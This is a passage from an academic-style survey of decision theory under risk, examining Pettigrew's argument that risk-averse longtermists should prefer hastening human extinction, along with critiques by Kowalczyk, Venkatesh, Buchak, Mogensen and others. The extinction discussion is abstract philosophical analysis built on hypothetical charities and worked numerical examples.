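| Weight at k = 1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 0.985 | about 0.015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities: the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. The first lowers the probability of extinction by as much as the second raises it, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. Pettigrew's text gives the change as one in ten thousand, but his figures use one in a hundred thousand (10⁻⁵), as do the calculations below.

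Someone who maximises expected value should choose the Happy Future Fund. It makes both extreme futures slightly more likely, but the happy one starts out a hundred times as probable, so its probability rises a hundred times as much. The gift adds about a billion units of expected value, whereas Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

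At k = 1.5 the ranking reverses. The long happy future gets a weight of about 1/300 of its probability, while the long miserable future gets 1.5 times its probability. The happy future therefore counts for about a fifth as much as the miserable one, despite being a hundred times as likely. Giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers REU by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The ranking switches at k = 1.41, which describes someone who values an even chance of seeing 100 new birds as much as seeing about 38 for certain.

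### How far the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew varied several of his assumptions. At k = 1.5 or above, giving to the Quiet End Foundation is still the best choice whatever the initial risk of extinction. The same is true if the gift changes that risk by anything from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². Including animals or digital minds in the total doesn't strengthen the case for the Happy Future Fund, since they could also suffer on a vast scale, as farm animals already do.

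The result is weaker if the happy future contains goods with no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one, such as art and knowledge that are valuable apart from the pleasure they give. Pettigrew says that at k = 1.5 the Quiet End Foundation still ranks above the Happy Future Fund as long as these goods multiply the happy future's value by no more than 2.5, and that at k = 1.6 it does so if they multiply it by 8. By direct calculation, the ranking reverses at factors of about 2.9 and 9. At k = 2 the factor would have to be about 900. Pettigrew is less persuaded that human existence is valuable however people live. He thinks we value humanity for what it can do, which it never does in the miserable future. He also thinks that past generations who hoped humanity would continue did not want it to continue in misery.

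The result also depends on whether the charities can improve the future as well as lengthen or shorten it. In Pettigrew's test, both charities in effect double the chance of the happy future and divide the chance of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice once n is slightly above 1. At k = 1.7, n must be almost 5, and at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation is still the better choice at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that sufficiently cautious longtermists would have to shift their efforts dramatically towards the quality of the future.

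The assumption about the miserable future's probability matters even more. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if that probability is below about one in 24 million; Pettigrew assumes one in ten million. If it is one in a billion, the fund wins at every moderate level of risk aversion, including k = 2 and even k = 10, because the gift then adds so little risk of misery that its benefit, a slightly better chance that humanity reaches the middling future, outweighs that risk. Nobody can estimate the probability of a billion years of misery to within a factor of a hundred, so this assumption alone leaves the result uncertain.

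Pettigrew's tests don't vary the value of the middling future alone, and he sets it surprisingly low, at 10¹¹ units. That is as much as 10 billion people would enjoy in ten years of extraordinary pleasure. Spread over a billion years, it gives an average welfare of one hundred-millionth of the level in the happy future. If the middling future were worth 7 × 10¹¹ units, his rule would favour the Happy Future Fund at k = 1.5. Slightly more than 10¹² would be enough at k = 2. These are still tiny amounts for a history of that length, and Pettigrew gives this future a 99% chance. Someone who expects ordinary human life to remain even modestly good can therefore accept his decision rule and still prefer to prevent extinction.

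### Preventing misery without extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question whether hastening extinction would be a good way to avoid a miserable future, even if avoiding one took priority over everything else. A donor could instead fund work against possible causes of such misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it raises the chance of middling and happy futures rather than the chance of extinction. This work would also benefit people alive today.

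Pettigrew's own numbers support them. The Quiet End Foundation raises the risk of extinction by one in a hundred thousand, but this lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. At k = 1.5, a programme that moved about 0.6 in a trillion of probability directly from the miserable future to the middling one would do as much good by the same standard, while shifting about 17 million times less probability than the foundation does.

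Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about the painless end that the model assumes. An attempt would probably have to be violent, and a failed one could leave the survivors in a worse world, with a higher risk of lasting misery. They grant that extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but argue that there are others.

Their other example tests REU itself. There is a 30% chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia. A planet with a dystopia is worth −100, one with a utopia is worth 100, and one with no civilisation is worth 0. With R(x) = x², an inhabited planet has an REU of −2, so it would be better empty. Humanity will therefore end its own civilisation, but it can choose whether to do so now or later. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology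 to prevent a civilisation from arising on a second planet.

Ending now leaves the second planet's gamble in place, with an REU of −2. Waiting gives a 15% chance of dystopia there, a 50% chance of an empty planet and a 35% chance of utopia, for an REU of −15.5. Waiting is therefore worse by REU, even though it can lead only to the same gamble or to an empty planet, which has a higher REU than the gamble. This happens because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Adding the empty planet as a middle outcome cuts utopia's weight by three quarters but dystopia's by less than half.

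Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon REU. The example weakens one familiar argument for delaying extinction, that humanity might later be able to prevent terrible risks elsewhere. But it is also awkward for anyone who relies on REU to avoid unacceptable gambles, since here the rule rejects a chance to prevent one without giving anything up.

Pettigrew presents his result as a challenge to longtermism, not a recommendation to hasten extinction, and remains "agnostic on the conclusion we should draw". Some readers will reject the longtermist's account of value, or consequentialism. Others may reject REU, which appeals largely because it fits the cautious choices sensible people make. Few of those people would end humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of misery when a happy future was a hundred times as likely. Expected value also has unwelcome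 results on this scale. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, any cut in the risk of extinction greater than 10⁻¹⁸ has higher expected value than saving a million people today.

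## Whose attitude to risk should govern choices for future people

Pettigrew's result applies only to donors who are cautious. Someone who is neutral about risk can accept every number in his model and still give to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew therefore adds a second argument, meant to apply to everyone, that a person making a moral choice should set aside her own attitude to risk and use one drawn from the people her choice will affect. Most people are risk averse and will probably remain so. Even a donor who is not risk averse would then have to choose cautiously on their behalf, and on Pettigrew's numbers that means hastening extinction.

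### Caution on behalf of strangers

The idea comes from Buchak. In an example of hers that Mogensen retells, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that a helper who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

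She generalises this into the Risk Principle. When we choose for someone, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) tentatively suggests that this limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. That makes R(½) equal to 1/6, so an even chance of seeing 100 new birds would be worth less than seeing 17 for certain. If R(x) = xᵏ, k is about 2.6, far above the 1.41 at which Pettigrew's ranking switches.

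Because nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, Buchak concludes that we should give much more weight to the worse outcomes when a decision mainly affects a large group of them. She illustrates this with two climate policies. For future people, unrestricted industry brings a 5% chance of −10,000 units and a 95% chance of 500. Limits on emissions bring a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. Industry has the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With k = 2.5, which Buchak uses as an example of great caution, the limits score −248 and industry −764. The limits score higher at any k above about 1.2, so preferring them doesn't require an attitude close to the most cautious that is reasonable.

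A default of caution needs justifying, because although a person who ends up badly off can complain that we took too much risk, one who ends up well off could equally complain that we took too little. Buchak admits that she does not know why we treat the two complaints differently, and appeals to ordinary practice. A driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

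### The roped hikers

Pettigrew thinks this default is too strong. The Risk Principle would forbid taking a risk for an acquaintance if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it. Pettigrew also thinks one very cautious citizen should not be able to veto a nuclear power station that nearly everyone else wants. He would use all the evidence about people's attitudes to risk, but give extra weight to the cautious attitudes.

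Pettigrew's main example is a group of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to go on or turn back, and has no time to ask the others. If she falls on the next stretch, all of them will be badly hurt. They agree about the chances and about how much reaching the summit and being injured matter, but five would go on and three would turn back, because their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

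One way to get this answer is to take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. Suppose the summit is worth 100, an injury 0 and turning back 60, and the chance of success is 70%. Going on is worth 70 to five risk-neutral hikers and 49 to three with k = 2. A plain average gives about 62, so the group should go on. If each cautious hiker counts double, the average falls to about 58.5 and the group should turn back.

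Averaging people's risk functions causes trouble for Pettigrew's own conclusion. REU is linear in the risk function, so the averaged function gives each option the average of the scores that different people would give it. On his figures, a gift to the Happy Future Fund scores about −9 million units at k = 1.5 but about a billion for someone neutral about risk, so one risk-neutral person outweighs more than a hundred moderately cautious ones. If risk-neutral people have even 1% of the total weight and everyone else has k = 1.5, the collective function favours preventing extinction. If everyone else has k = 2, 2% is enough. Pettigrew's evidence that most people are risk averse doesn't come close to ruling this out. He offers the average only as an illustration, and other methods give different results. Averaging the exponents, for example, would give a population split evenly between k = 1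 and k = 2 a collective k of 1.5, which favours extinction. His argument was supposed to bind everyone, but it depends on a choice of formula that he leaves open.

Pettigrew also limits his principle to choices that might harm someone. For example, a traveller booking a holiday for herself and a cautious friend is allowed to choose Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is certain to be very good. The principle does not rule this out, because even the worst outcome is a good holiday.

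Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this restriction suggests a simpler explanation of the hikers case, which is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his general attitude to risk. And it permits someone to give a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, without any special exception. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not insist that there is such a duty, only that it fits people's intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious does.

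They also see no principle behind that extra weight. If all reasonable complaints matter, we could give them equal weight by using a plain average of reasonable attitudes. Or we could rank one option above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude, which would leave many choices undecided. They also doubt that we should defer to other people's attitudes at all. Buchak treats an attitude to risk as a person's own judgement about how to pursue her goals, not as part of what is good for her. An elected representative or legal guardian may have to follow that judgement, but it is less clear why a donor should.

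### Two ways to choose for a group

Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, and asks what this requires when a choice affects several people. One method, which Pettigrew uses, combines their risk functions and applies the result to total welfare. The other evaluates each person's prospect using her own risk function, then adds up these values. If everyone maximises expected utility and agrees on the probabilities, the two methods give the same answer for any fixed group of people. With other attitudes to risk, they can give different answers.

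In an example from Mogensen's working paper, two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have R(x) = x². Either each gets 5 units of welfare for certain, or a fair coin toss decides which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. Total welfare is certain to be 11 with the coin toss and 10 without it, so the coin toss is better on the first method. But a half chance of 11 has an REU of 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 for each person. Their REUs sum to 5.5 with the coin toss and 10 without it, so the coin toss is worse on the second method.

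Mogensen argues that respect supports the second method. Buchak says we should "take only the risks that no one could reasonably reject", and here both people would reject the coin. Imposing it on them for their own good resembles paternalism, because it replaces their judgement with someone else's. Yet a utilitarian cannot reject the coin, since it produces more welfare whichever way it lands.

A critic might reply that this is a problem only for utilitarians. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could deny that 11 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5. Mogensen's second example avoids this reply by using the preferences that Allais described. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With 100 lottery tickets, the two choices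 can be set up so that they differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. Under expected utility they should therefore make no difference. Mogensen gives one of the choices to each person (winnings in millions of dollars):

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
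| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If welfare is the square root of winnings and R(x) = x², Afryea's risk-weighted expected utility is 1 under F and 0.992 under E, and Beom-seok's is 0.022 under F and 0.012 under E, so both prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, the two gambles produce the same pair of winnings and differ only in who gets which. Any impartial theory of value, utilitarian or not, must rank the outcomes equally. Anyone who thinks we ought to choose F must therefore care about something besides how good the outcomes are, and can't be a consequentialist.

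Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar case. If choosing F made some third person worse off, it would be hard to justify that choice to her, since F does no more good than E. They take this as a reason to deny that people's attitudes to risk reflect their interests. On either reading, a longtermist who cares only about outcomes has little reason to adopt the risk attitudes of the people she affects.

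### Pettigrew's defence

Pettigrew had anticipated that his method would sometimes override what everyone wants. In his example, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob has k = 1.4. Option A gives Ann 12 units on heads and −8 on tails, and gives Bob nothing. Option B gives Bob that gamble and Ann 1 unit for certain. Both prefer A, because the gamble is worth 2 to Ann and −0.42 to Bob. Yet B's total is one unit higher whether the coin lands heads or tails, so any plausible rule for promoting total welfare would choose B. Pettigrew concludes that the conflict comes from allowing people to differ about risk and is not a special defect of his proposal. He cites a 2020 result by the philosopher Simon Blessenohl, according to which such a conflict requires only two people who rank some pair of options differently.

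A case from Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, makes this defence less convincing. Two states are equally likely, and two people have the same attitude to risk:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 |
| Plan D | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 |

Cat faces 32 or 56 under C, and 32 or 60 under D. Dan faces 24 or 32 under C, and 28 or 32 under D. Each has a better prospect under D on any sensible attitude to risk. Nebel aimed the case at a theory of Buchak's that gives extra weight to the worse off, but the same conflict can arise with total welfare. The totals are 64 or 80 under C, and 60 or 92 under D. With R(½) = 1/6, Buchak's suggested limit, C scores 66.7 and D scores 65.3, so the first method favours C, the plan neither person wants. Expected total welfare is 72 under C and 76 under D, so an ordinary utilitarian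 would choose D, the plan both want. Here the conflict does come from applying a cautious risk function to the total.

In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) replies to a draft of Mogensen's paper. He argues that utilitarianism leaves our attitude to risk open, just as it leaves open which of several reasonable sets of probabilities to use. We therefore have to justify to people our choice of risk function, not the decision that results from it. If they object that they all preferred the other option, we can answer that each of them was considering her own welfare, while we were considering everyone's.

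Mogensen's first answer is that if promoting good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and several risk functions serve that aim equally well, then morality favours none of them. A duty to use the function that the affected people share must then have another source, such as respect. His second answer is that respect would hardly apply only to their risk function. If we choose E when both people want F, we can't defend ourselves by saying that E maximises the REU of total welfare by the risk function they share, because F does equally well on every risk function.

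The first answer seems right, and it considerably weakens Pettigrew's argument. A consequentialist who finds several risk functions permissible may use her own, so his result again applies only to people who are themselves cautious. Only those who reject consequentialism would have a duty to adopt other people's caution, and his argument was not aimed at them.

### People who may never exist

Mogensen thinks that someone who rejects consequentialism could not use the second method to argue for extinction, because the method requires a value for each person's whole prospect. A person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so her REU is undefined. Buchak's climate example avoids this problem by assuming the same group of future people under both policies, but that assumption cannot hold when one of the possible outcomes is extinction.

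We could consider only people who are certain to exist and treat everyone else's welfare as a separate, impersonal matter. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk nearly irrelevant to the far future. Or we could count non-existence as a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do, but Mogensen thinks non-existent people have no level of welfare, not even zero.

Counting non-existence as zero also has strange results under REU. Suppose a couple will have one of a million equally likely children, and that the child has a 99.9% chance of a life worth 100 and a 0.1% chance of one worth −100. With R(x) = x², a child who was certain to exist would have an REU of 99.6. But each possible child has only about a one-in-a-million chance of the good life, and squaring that chance gives it almost no weight. The million children's REUs add up to about −0.2, so the method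 counts against having a child. It would also count against humanity's survival, but only for reasons that count against almost every birth.

Another possibility is to work out each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists, add these up, and then apply REU again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this with an example from the philosopher Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, everyone has R(x) = x², and a dash means that the person doesn't exist:

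| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gambles differ only in that H gives Csaba a life worth living in state 3. Under G, each state has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10, so G scores 4 + R(⅔) × 6, or 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method treats those states as a single event. In that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth 2.5 each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or nothing, worth 0.25. The sum is 5.25, so H scores 4 + R(⅔) × 1.25, or 4.56, which is much lower than G's score even though H only adds a good life.

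This happens because the method applies the risk function twice when the population stays the same and only once when it changes. Applying REU directly to total welfare avoids the mistake and gives H a score of 6.78, but that is the first method, which Mogensen has argued does not show people the right kind of respect. He knows of no principle that passes both tests, though he doesn't prove that none exists.

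Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a related difficulty that also affects the first method. Our choices may change which attitudes to risk future people have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. The second is certain to be fairly satisfied, but will grow up to love risk. Whichever option she chooses, she should have chosen the other, because the first child's attitude favours waiting and the second child's attitude favours the earlier gamble.

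She could instead judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but this fails in another case. A couple can raise a child in a suburb, who will become cautious, or a different child in a city, who will become bold. Each child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, worth, say, 100 or −100 in the city and 101 or −99 in the suburb. If the cautious child has k = 2 and the bold one k = ½, the suburb scores −49 and the city 41. The couple would have to choose the city, although it offers the same chances of slightly worse lives.

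Pettigrew's principle, which helps somewhat here, is that if we would reject a risk on behalf of each possible population taken alone, we should also reject it when we don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be risk averse, and point out that the puzzles return if some are merely more cautious than others. Over a billion years of history, populations would have ample time to differ in this way.

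More recent work has focused on Buchak's wider theory. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people choosing principles for a society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In a July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for taking risks on behalf of others, based on a close link between that problem and the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. Her abstract covers people whether or not we know their attitudes to risk, but it doesn't cover people who may never exist.
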